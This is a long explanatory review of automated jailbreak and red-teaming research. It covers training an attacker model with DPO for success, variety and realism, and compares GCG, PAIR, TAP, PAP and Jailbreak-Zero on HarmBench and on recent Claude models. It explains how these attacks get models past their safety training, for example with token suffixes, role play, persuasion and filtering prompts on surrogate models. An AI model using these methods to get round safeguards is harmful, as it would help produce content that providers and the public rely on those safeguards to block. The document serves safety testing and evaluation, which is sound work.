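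where $\mathrm{ASR}_p$ is the share of proposals for policy $p$ that succeed, after the removal of prompts too similar to earlier successes. Two prompts are too similar if they have at least a third of their pairs of neighbouring words or word fragments in common. "Suggest a stew with groundnuts" and "Suggest a soup with groundnuts" share two of their six different word pairs, so they count as one prompt. The full definition also averages over languages, but the results here are for English only.

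Coverage moves in steps of about seven percentage points because there are 14 policies. Raising a policy's ASR from 9.9% to 10.1% adds a full step, but raising it from 11% to 90% adds nothing.

Diversity counts topics. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. The number of topics $n_p$ is the number of groups plus the number of prompts that belong to no group:

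$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} n_p.$$

This result is a cluster count, so it depends on how close two prompts must be to be grouped together. Hu and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that the counts changed a lot, but an attacker trained for variety produced more clusters than one trained only for success at every one.

Fidelity compares the wording of the generated prompts with that of real ones. Hu and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. They then measured how well this model $\pi_D$ predicts each word $w_{k+1}$ of a text from the words before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

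$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi_D(w_{k+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k)\Big).$$

If the model gives every actual next word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fidelity is the perplexity of the real prompts divided by that of the generated ones, averaged over the policies:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_D}{\mathrm{PPL}_p}.$$

A score of 0.5 means roughly that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones.

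### Adjusting an attacker without training it

Before training, the attacker covered 9 of the 14 policies, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21.1%, a diversity of 196.1 and a fidelity of 0.475. The target's size made little difference. The same prompts had an ASR of 19.8% against Llama 3.1 70B and 21.9% to 29.9% against six Qwen and Mistral models.

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of shifting the balance without training. One was meant to increase variety. For each proposal in the second half of the run, they gave the attacker a randomly chosen earlier success and told it to pick a different topic. Diversity rose to 225.3, but the attack success rate fell to 16.3%.

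To increase realism, they let a second small model, also trained on user prompts, influence the choice of each word:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{attacker}}(w_{k+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{user}}(w_{k+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, fidelity, the measure of realism, rose only from 0.475 to 0.498, while the ASR fell to 12.6%, a relative drop of 40%.

### Learning from pairs of prompts

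For larger improvements, Hu and colleagues trained the attacker with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to teach models which of two replies people prefer. Hu and colleagues instead paired a successful prompt $x^+$ with an unsuccessful prompt $x^-$ for the same policy.

DPO starts from the standard objective for training an attacker, which has the solution $\pi^*(x) = \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}/Z$. Solving this for the reward gives

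$$R(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The unknown constant $Z$ cancels out of the difference between two rewards. DPO models the probability that $x^+$ beats $x^-$ as $\sigma\big(R(x^+)-R(x^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Substituting the formula for the reward gives a loss that contains only the attacker's own probabilities:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_0(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_0(x^-)}\right).$$

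Each training step makes $x^+$ more probable and $x^-$ less probable. The step is larger when the attacker ranks $x^-$ above $x^+$. Training needs no new replies from the target or the judge, because these were collected beforehand.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the KL penalty in the objective helps preserve variety, but it doesn't do so reliably, because DPO has the same lopsided solution as reinforcement learning when $\beta$ is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which people only slightly prefer one synonym to another, yet the model that best satisfies the objective can use one of them nearly every time.

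Jailbreak-Zero pairs a prompt that scored five out of five with one that scored three or less. Excluding prompts that scored four removes some ambiguous cases, but not all. As the filter table shows, a prompt that works 80% of the time has a 33% chance of becoming a positive example and a 26% chance of being eligible as a negative one.

### Changing the data to change the attacker

The tester controls the balance between success, variety and realism by choosing the pairs. The basic dataset has 2,000 random pairs for each policy in training and rewards only success.

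To increase variety, Hu and colleagues start from a larger pool, such as 5,000 pairs per policy, and remove near-duplicates until 2,000 remain. The program finds the two most similar successful prompts and deletes whichever is more similar to its other closest neighbours. It protects the other from deletion because that prompt now represents both. Suppose a pool contains 4,000 nearly identical groundnut prompts and 1,000 very different satay prompts. Deleting 3,000 groundnut prompts would leave 1,000 of each and reduce the groundnut share from 80% to 50%. The attacker would then be less likely to learn to rely on groundnut prompts.

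To improve realism, the training data also includes pairs of prompts that both succeeded, one with low perplexity and one with high. Because both succeeded, the attacker doesn't learn to succeed more often from these pairs, but mainly to prefer the more natural, low-perplexity wording.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The ASR is the average share of proposals that succeed, and the numbers of pairs are per policy:

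| Attacker | Policies covered | ASR | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, with both adjustments ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |
| Trained on success alone | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Near-duplicates removed from 3,000 pairs | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 54.9% | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| Near-duplicates removed from 5,000 pairs | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
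| Success alone, plus 500 fidelity pairs | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 53.5% | 173.6 | 0.520 |
| Success alone, plus 1,000 fidelity pairs | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Combined: near-duplicates removed from 5,000 pairs, plus 1,000 fidelity pairs | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Hu and colleagues print 85.9% where the table has 85.7%, but 12 of 14 is 85.7%.

Training on success alone more than doubled the ASR but made the prompts somewhat less varied and less natural. Removing near-duplicates from the larger pool then nearly doubled diversity, from 181.9 to 346.4, and lowered ASR by only 3.7 percentage points. Adding a thousand fidelity pairs raised fidelity by 0.120 and lowered ASR by 5.3 points. This was a better trade-off than mixing in the user model, which had raised fidelity by 0.023 and lowered ASR by 8.5 points.

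The combined attacker did better than the untrained one on every measure. It did worse than the specialised attackers on the measures they were trained for, because the two kinds of data partly work against each other. Adding fidelity pairs lowered diversity from 346.4 to 321.0, and the combined attacker's fidelity was 0.506, compared with 0.553 for the same number of fidelity pairs without removing near-duplicates.

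Part of the gain in diversity over the untrained attacker may come from having more successes, since a policy with 200 successful prompts can have at most 200 topics. A difference in successes can't explain the gap between 181.9 and 346.4, because the attacker with more topics had the lower ASR.

A tester could also reward variety directly during reinforcement learning. Padmakumar and colleagues tried this and sometimes got an attacker whose attacks were both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. But the extra reward made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

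### Policies left out of training

Hu and colleagues trained the attacker only on the nine policies it already covered, leaving out sex-related crimes, privacy, sexual content, elections and abuse of code interpreters. The attacker saw no successful prompts for these five, yet training raised the ASR two- to fourfold on both trained and untrained policies. The attacker trained on success alone covered 13 policies, so it must have reached the 10% threshold on at least four of the five untrained ones.

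Jailbreak-Zero's attacker had evidently learned something about getting past its target's safeguards that doesn't depend on the topic. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker improved by a factor of only 1.4 on goals held back from training, but a different kind of judge scored it on those goals than in training. Jailbreak-Zero used the same judge, Llama Guard, throughout, so part of what its attacker carried over to new policies could be a way of triggering that judge.

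Adding data beyond 3,000 pairs per policy lowered the ASR on the new policies, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to techniques that suit the training policies. They therefore settled on 2,000 pairs. Because they used the new policies to choose the size of the dataset, the results on those policies are slightly too favourable as a forecast for an untested policy.

Most of the successful prompts also worked on other models. Of the prompts found on Llama 3 8B, 81% to 87% succeeded on four Mistral and Qwen models. When prompts found on those four models were tested on Llama 3 8B, 61% to 63% succeeded for three of the models and 89% for Qwen3 32B. Rainbow Teaming's prompts transferred far less evenly. Jailbreak-Zero's strict filter probably helps, since a prompt that works five times out of five on one model can still work on a somewhat more resistant one, but the two studies also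 used different models and attackers.

### Two rounds of retraining the target

Hu and colleagues then simulated what a developer would do with the prompts. They trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, using refusals that they generated with Llama 2's safety instructions. Next, they collected fresh pairs against the retrained target, trained the attacker on those and measured again. They did this twice:

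| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the untrained attacker | 21.1% | 17.5% | 13.7% |
| ASR of the trained attacker | 48.4% | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| Diversity of the untrained attacker | 196.1 | 182.3 | 165.3 |
| Diversity of the trained attacker | 321.0 | 302.3 | 306.3 |

After two rounds, the target was about a third safer against the untrained attacker and about a fifth safer against an attacker that adapted. Most of the improvement against the adapting attacker came in the first round. A developer who kept testing with the untrained attacker would overestimate the progress.

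The trained attacker also found about as many topics after the second round as after the first, so the target's remaining weaknesses were not limited to a few subjects. Rainbow Teaming's second search still found many successful prompts.

The experiment gives less information about how well retraining can work. It ran only two rounds on one small target and didn't test whether the target began to refuse harmless requests. Without that test, it's hard to compare this recipe with one that lowers the ASR further but makes the model less useful.

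### Weaknesses of the scores

Llama Guard supplies the policies, selects the training pairs and measures the final ASR. Using the same source for the policies and the judge helps because Meta trained Llama Guard on exactly these definitions. The *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card reports that on Meta's own English test, the judge had an F1 score of 0.939 and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe replies. But a tester who writes a new policy, such as the peanut rule, can't assume that the same judge will apply it as accurately.

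Llama Guard 3 looks weaker as a judge outside Meta's test. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025), people labelled replies to 1,000 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 agreed with them 77.67% of the time on average. The people agreed with one another only 75.48% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from unclear cases that no judge could settle.

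The judge, Llama Guard 3, also can't check some policies. A reply counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge. Llama Guard 3 started from the same pretrained model as the target, Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unlikely to know facts that the target doesn't. Defamation and intellectual property are two of the nine policies used for training, and an attacker trained on wrong verdicts for these policies learns to cause more of them.

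Fidelity has a similar problem. The same GPT-2 model chose the fidelity pairs and scored the results, so the attacker may partly have learned to write text that this particular model predicts well. This is less of a worry because Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they measured fidelity with a small Gemma model.

A more basic limitation is that perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not whether anyone would send the prompt. A long, fluent request for a peanut recipe, presented as research for a novel, can have low perplexity even if no customer of the canteen would write it, while a short, misspelled question from a real pupil can have high perplexity. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritising fidelity when the aim is to estimate how often a product breaks its rules in live use. The fidelity score alone can't support such an estimate, because the attacker still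 writes every prompt to cause a failure.

The diversity score depends mostly on the request in each prompt and only slightly on the technique used to make it. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) measured this with Qwen3 Embedding 8B, the embedding model that Jailbreak-Zero uses. Prompts with the same request and the same technique had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the technique lowered it to 0.649, and changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. With a second list of techniques, the technique mattered somewhat more, but the request still had about three times as much effect. An attacker that found 321 topics per policy could therefore get a high diversity score even if it used the same technique, such as setting the request in a play, for nearly all of them.

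Song and colleagues reward variety of technique separately. Their attacker writes several attempts at the same request, a judge labels the techniques in each, and rare techniques earn more. If role play makes up 90% of the techniques in a group and shopping lists 10%, the main part of the reward is $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ for role play and $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$ for shopping lists. A second reward favours prompts whose embeddings still differ from one another after information about the request is removed. Only attempts that succeed well enough earn either reward.

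The resulting attacker succeeded with 1.6 to 2.0 times as many techniques as the strongest earlier methods against three frontier models, counted using a different list of techniques from the one used in training. It also got the model it had trained against to comply with 98.8% of AdvBench requests within ten tries. An attacker can therefore combine high success with varied techniques, at least for a fixed list of requests. However, Song and colleagues' third aim was speed rather than realism.

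### How far the claim of Pareto optimality holds

An attacker is Pareto optimal if no other attacker is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Hu and colleagues write in the preprint's conclusion that Jailbreak-Zero achieves Pareto optimality. In the conclusion of the July 2026 conference version, they write only that training moves the attacker closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal attackers, though the abstract still mentions optimality.

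The more modest wording fits the evidence better. The combined attacker beats the untrained one on all four measures, which proves that the untrained attacker was not Pareto optimal, but not that the combined one is. None of the six trained attackers in the table beats another on all four measures, but this is easy to achieve because each attacker only has to be ahead of any other on one measure.

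The table also contains no attackers from other research groups. Hu and colleagues compared Jailbreak-Zero with other methods only by ASR on HarmBench. A GFlowNet attacker or a Rainbow Teaming archive might do better on diversity or fidelity at the same ASR. A fair test would have to give each method the same attempt budget and judge.

Small differences within the table may be due to chance, because each configuration has only one result. Three identical runs of Tava's attacker differed by up to 16 percentage points in their success rates during training. DPO on a fixed dataset may vary less, but the gap between 56.2% and 54.9% is still weak evidence of a real difference. The doubling of the ASR and the near-doubling of diversity are much larger effects, and they are good evidence that a tester can gain a lot of variety and lose only a little success by editing the training data.

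## How do these methods compare with attacks that optimise one prompt at a time?

Hu and colleagues compared Jailbreak-Zero with other groups' methods on a list of specific requests instead of policies. Most of those methods were single-prompt attacks, which search for one prompt that works for a given request. The main attacks differ in what they change about the prompt and in what information they get from a refusal.

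### Searching token by token

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the white-box attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or word fragments. The search looks for a suffix that makes the target open its reply with something like "Sure, here is a recipe for peanut brittle", because a model that has started this way usually goes on to give the recipe. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ are the tokens of the desired opening, GCG minimises

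$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The target opening repeats the request because, if the goal were only the word "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead.

In each round, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would lower the loss, because computing the loss for all of them would take too long. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, computes the exact loss for each and makes the swap with the lowest loss. After 500 rounds, it has tried about 256,000 candidates.

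AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way as GCG but considers replacements at only one position per step. With the same number of candidates, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of requests on Llama 2 7B and GCG succeeded on 56%.

The search finds a universal suffix by adding up the losses for many requests. One suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones on Llama 2 7B. Transfer to commercial models was less reliable than it looks from the best figures. On GPT-3.5, the best suffix of ordinary length broke 47.4% of requests, and the attack success rate reached 86.6% only when a request counted as broken if any of four suffixes worked. Transfer rose during the first half of a run and then fell, apparently because the suffix had become too specialised for the models it was optimised on.

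Coding agents now improve these algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could read and modify more than 30 published attacks wrote new ones that succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests against an open safety classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing attack.

### Rewriting the request in plain language

The other attacks write readable prompts and need only black-box access. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker gets the prompt, reply and score and uses them to revise the prompt. The target receives only the latest prompt. If the cooking assistant refused to give a recipe for brittle because of allergies, the attacker might set its next request at a dinner for peanut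 farmers.

PAIR runs 30 such conversations for each request, with at most three prompts in each, so it uses no more than 90 target replies per request. It succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna 13B, an open model with little safety training, and needed an average of ten replies per success. It succeeded on 4 requests against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1.

Much of PAIR's success probably comes from starting many separate attempts, and revising prompts contributed less than the method's design suggests. Successes were most likely on the first or second prompt, and when Chao and colleagues allowed more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

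TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker writes several variations of each stored prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. The target answers the rest. If none succeeds, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts and branches again. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, in which

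$$S_{t+1} = \text{the } W \text{ highest-scoring prompts in } V_t.$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of variations that passed the first check in round $t$, and $W$ is the number kept. PAIR corresponds to one path through the tree with no pruning.

TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 target replies, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with branching or pruning removed. Without branching, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, its success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but it needed nearly twice as many target replies.

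PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) uses no feedback in its basic form. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, 2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic or authority, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a request using a given technique. For the cooking assistant, a request rewritten as an appeal to authority might mention that the county dietitian recommends peanut brittle for sports days.

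PAP's best-known result, an attack success rate of over 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, comes from a stronger version of the attack. Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on prompts that had already worked, then tried different techniques on each request for up to ten trials.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which Zhou and colleagues included in their comparison, saves the strategies it learns in a growing library and reuses them on later requests. The attack takes a lot of resources to set up because it has to build this library.

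### HarmBench and its comparison of methods

By early 2024, researchers had tested these attacks in at least nine different ways, so nobody could rank them. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench as a common test. It has 510 harmful requests in seven areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation: 200 ordinary text requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background document, and 110 that come with an image. HarmBench cuts off every target reply at the same length, because the length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when phrase matching was the judge.

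They ran 18 attacks on 33 models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 200 ordinary requests for some of these models. "Zero-shot" is a version of Perez and colleagues' simplest generator, adapted to write prompts for a given request, and "no attack" means sending the request unchanged.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | PAP | Zero-shot | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
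| Vicuna 7B | 90.0% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 16.4% | 27.8% | 21.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 31.1% | 79.3% | 83.0% |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 20.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.0% (transferred) | 39.0% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.1% (transferred) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0% |

No attack was best everywhere, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Rewriting requests could also lower the success rate. Zephyr 7B, which had no specific safety training, answered 83% of the unmodified requests, but only 31.1% of PAP's prompts succeeded, probably because the rewording often led the model to answer a slightly different question.

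The columns are only partly comparable, because HarmBench averages success over all the prompts that a method submits for a request. GCG, PAIR and TAP submit only the one prompt that their search selected, while PAP submits five and the zero-shot generator submits several. The scores for PAP and the zero-shot generator are therefore success rates per prompt, and the share of requests they break at least once could be much higher.

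This helps explain why PAP's ASR on Llama 2 7B was over 92% in one study and 0.7% in another. Mazeika and colleagues also had to use an untrained rewriting model, since the trained one wasn't public. Later researchers have tested PAP in much the same way. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used it to generate 1,000 prompts by applying each of five techniques once to each of 200 HarmBench requests.

The success rate also depends on which model guides the search. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models inside PAIR and TAP with Mixtral, an open model, to save money. When they instead ran TAP against GPT-4 with GPT-4 as the judge, 81.9% of the resulting prompts succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. Attacking GPT-4 Turbo directly with Mixtral as the judge succeeded 41.7% of the time.

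Published success rates for GCG on the same model differ, even though its algorithm is fully specified. For Llama 2 7B, they include 56% from Zou and colleagues, 34.5% from HarmBench and 2% from Chao and colleagues. The studies used different requests and judges, and Chao and colleagues also kept Llama 2's default system prompt, which makes the model refuse more often.

### Jailbreak-Zero on named requests

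For the HarmBench comparison, Hu and colleagues used the untrained version of Jailbreak-Zero. Its attacker got one of the 200 ordinary requests instead of a policy. The table gives the share of requests broken:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Hardened Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% | 44% | 2% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| PAIR | 34% | 66% | 22% | 39.0% | 3.0% |
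| PAP | – | – | – | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 26% | – | – |
| Adaptive Attack | 48% | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 60% | 88% | 44% | – | – |
| Best-of-N | – | – | – | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| Bijection | – | – | – | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| J2 | – | – | – | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | 78% | 100% | 83% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Jailbreak-Zero has the highest success rate in every column, though it ties with Adaptive Attack on Llama 3 8B. On GPT-4o, it leads J2, which attacks over several turns, by only two percentage points. Its lead is much larger over other attacks that use a single readable prompt. The best of these, Code Attack, succeeded on 70.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 39.5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

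The 96.0% is the share of requests for which at least one of 30 prompts worked. The attacker wrote 1,000 prompts for each request. Two surrogate models, Llama 3.1 8B and the hardened Llama 3 8B, answered each prompt five times, and a judge gave the prompt a point for each harmful reply. Only the 30 prompts with the most points went to the real target. If each of those 30 had an independent 10% chance of success, they would break 96% of requests.

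That selection took ten surrogate replies per proposal, or about two million for the whole list. However, the attack needs at most 30 replies from the target per request, compared with PAIR's 90, so it costs little in fees and gives the target's provider few chances to notice it.

The hardened Llama 3 was both a surrogate and a target, so Jailbreak-Zero had in effect tried all 1,000 proposals on that target before choosing its 30. The 83% result therefore doesn't test transfer, and it required thousands of replies from the target for each request.

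On all three open models, the HarmBench classifier both ranked the proposals and determined which had succeeded, which HarmBench's rules forbid. The 78% on Llama 2 7B has only this second problem, because Llama 2 wasn't a surrogate.

The figures for the commercial models don't depend on the classifier in this way, because GPT-4o judged the final replies using different instructions. They are better evidence that the prompts work, although GPT-4o was judging its own replies for one of the two targets. Because the judges differ, the 99.5% on GPT-4o and the 78% on Llama 2 7B aren't directly comparable.

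The figures for the rival methods evidently come from several different tests. Best-of-N's 88.7% and 78.0% correspond to 141 and 124 of the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Bijection's 91.2% can't be a share of 200 requests, since 182 would be 91.0% and 183 would be 91.5%. All 15 rival figures for the open models are even numbers, which would be unlikely with 200 requests but is what 50 requests would produce. If Adversarial Reasoning's 60% comes from 50 requests, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%.

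### The comparison with equal budgets

Hu and colleagues anticipated the objection about budgets and reran two of the rivals themselves. All three methods used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker, first with the same number of attacker queries and then with the same number of tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens:

| Method | Equal on | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | Both | 98.0% | 92.0% |
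| PAIR | Queries | 56.5% | 28.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Queries | 91.0% | 37.5% |
| PAIR | Tokens | 39.0% | 22.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Tokens | 86.5% | 37.0% |

A better attacker and an equal budget raised PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ninefold from the 3.0% in the main table, which had greatly understated what PAIR can do. AutoDAN-Turbo came within seven percentage points of Jailbreak-Zero on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo both remained more than 50 points behind Jailbreak-Zero, a gap too large to be explained by chance or small differences in the set-up.

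The budgets are still not fully equal. The first counts only calls to the attacker, so it leaves out Jailbreak-Zero's surrogate replies, and Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the second includes them. They also don't specify how PAIR used its larger budget. Long conversations would have wasted much of it, since PAIR's attacker tends to repeat itself after many rounds, while extra conversations of three prompts each would have brought PAIR closer to Jailbreak-Zero's approach. They didn't include TAP, which branches and prunes and would have been a stronger baseline than PAIR.

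In a separate test, replacing Gemma 3 27B with Vicuna 13B as the attacker lowered Jailbreak-Zero's ASR per request from 99.5% to 82.0% on GPT-4o and from 96.0% to 30.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two other recent models, Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 85% or more on both targets. Replacing Jailbreak-Zero's instructions with PAIR's made almost no difference. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing the attacker lowered ASR about as much as changing the method did. When a new attack comes with a new attacker model, readers can easily credit the attack with gains that come from the model.

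The same test is good evidence of transfer, since prompts chosen on surrogates with only 8 billion parameters got two much larger commercial models to comply with nearly every request. Prompts also transferred between open models in the policy-based test, at rates mostly above 80% per prompt. But for the commercial models, Hu and colleagues report only whether any of 30 prompts worked, so the success rate of a single transferred prompt is unknown and could be far lower.

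With a strong attacker, writing many prompts at once and filtering them on small models still appears to work at least as well as revising prompts one by one after these checks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it worked much better. The evidence doesn't establish that Jailbreak-Zero beats every rival given the same total resources, and the exact margins on the open models deserve little weight.

### Cost, readability and variety

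The methods place very different demands on a tester. The table shows what each needs for one request:

| Method | Access to the target | Budget for one request | Readable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | About 256,000 candidates | No |
| PAIR | Replies only | At most 90 target replies | Yes |
| TAP | Replies only | About 29 target replies on GPT-4 | Yes |
| PAP | Replies only | One target reply per technique tried | Yes |
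| AutoDAN-Turbo | Replies only | 3 to 258 model calls, after 60,000 in preparation | Yes |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Replies only | 1,000 proposals, 10,000 surrogate replies and up to 30 target replies | Yes |

Readability matters partly because gibberish is easy to block. When Chao and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B a filter that rejects text with unusually high perplexity, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. Readable prompts also tend to transfer better. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4, although GCG's transferred slightly better than PAIR's to GPT-3.5.

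Prompts that weren't written for a particular request can also transfer well. Diao and colleagues compared their Hard set with four attacks that rewrite requests from a list. Across eight models, the Hard set's ASR per prompt ranged from 43.5% to 83.8%, while that of CodeChameleon, one of the four attacks, ranged from 2.0% to 87.0%. The comparison favours the Hard set because a filter had already selected its prompts for likely success. Its requests may also be milder, since GPT-4o recognised a risk in 70% of the Hard prompts, compared with at least 91% of the prompts from each of the four attacks.

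Single-prompt attacks produce little variety because they aren't designed to. Running one on a list of 200 requests gives at most 200 topics, all chosen by whoever wrote the list. The techniques can also be repetitive. PAIR's attacker had instructions for role play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority, but role play alone could get Vicuna to comply with 82 of the 88 requests on which PAIR succeeded. This doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know whether a model can be made to comply with a request, but a developer who trained a model on those prompts would mostly teach it to resist role play.

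### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. R2D2, the defence in the fourth row of the HarmBench table, shows this. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse a pool of 180 GCG prompts, which they kept re-optimising as the model changed. Afterwards, GCG succeeded on none of the 200 ordinary requests and could no longer reach a low loss. A tester with only GCG would have concluded that the model was extremely robust, but TAP succeeded on 76.5% of the same requests.

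An attack can also fail for reasons outside the model. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 23% of requests to GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and on none at the medium setting. But at the medium setting, the service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model produced any text. The 0% result describes how well the attack works against the product, but it doesn't show that more reasoning makes the model itself safer.

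When a dataset-level method has few successes in a category of harm, the target may handle that category well or the attacker may be bad at it. The attack success rate can't distinguish between the two, and attacks that optimise one prompt at a time have the same difficulty with individual prompts. For example, Jailbreak-Zero's untrained attacker failed to cover some policies, but after training it covered most of them against the same target.

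A single-prompt attack is the better test when one particular answer would do serious damage, because it estimates the worst case for a named request under a given budget. A failure to break the request means little unless several different attacks have been tried. Dataset-level red-teaming is the better test when a developer has a rule and wants to know how many kinds of reply break it, since nobody can list in advance all the requests that would produce those replies. Jailbreak-Zero was built for dataset-level red-teaming, but its HarmBench scores measure success on named requests. They show that it's a strong attack on those requests, but not how much of a policy its prompts cover.

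## What have large automated campaigns found in the models of 2026?

Most of the targets in those comparisons date from 2023 or 2024. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers three newer Claude models from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco ran the attacks with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit in which an attacker model works through a list of requests without human help.

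### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

The list has 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. Franco used four attacks. In three of them, a language model rewrites each request: TAP uses up to three rounds of branching, PAIR makes up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel conversations, and PAP makes one persuasive rewrite without feedback. The fourth, H4RM3L, applies six fixed disguises to the request, such as a cipher or a role-play template.

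During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from different companies then read every flagged reply, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them called the reply harmful. The table gives the resulting ASR per attempt:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
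| PAIR | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | Not run |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% (902 of 15,652) | 2.72% (426 of 15,652) | 8.19% (1,282 of 15,652) |

The last row is the best basis for comparing the models, because TAP and PAP covered all 55 subcategories for all three, while PAIR covered only 38 for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. The newest model has the highest rate, so a developer can't assume that a new version is at least as robust as the one before it.

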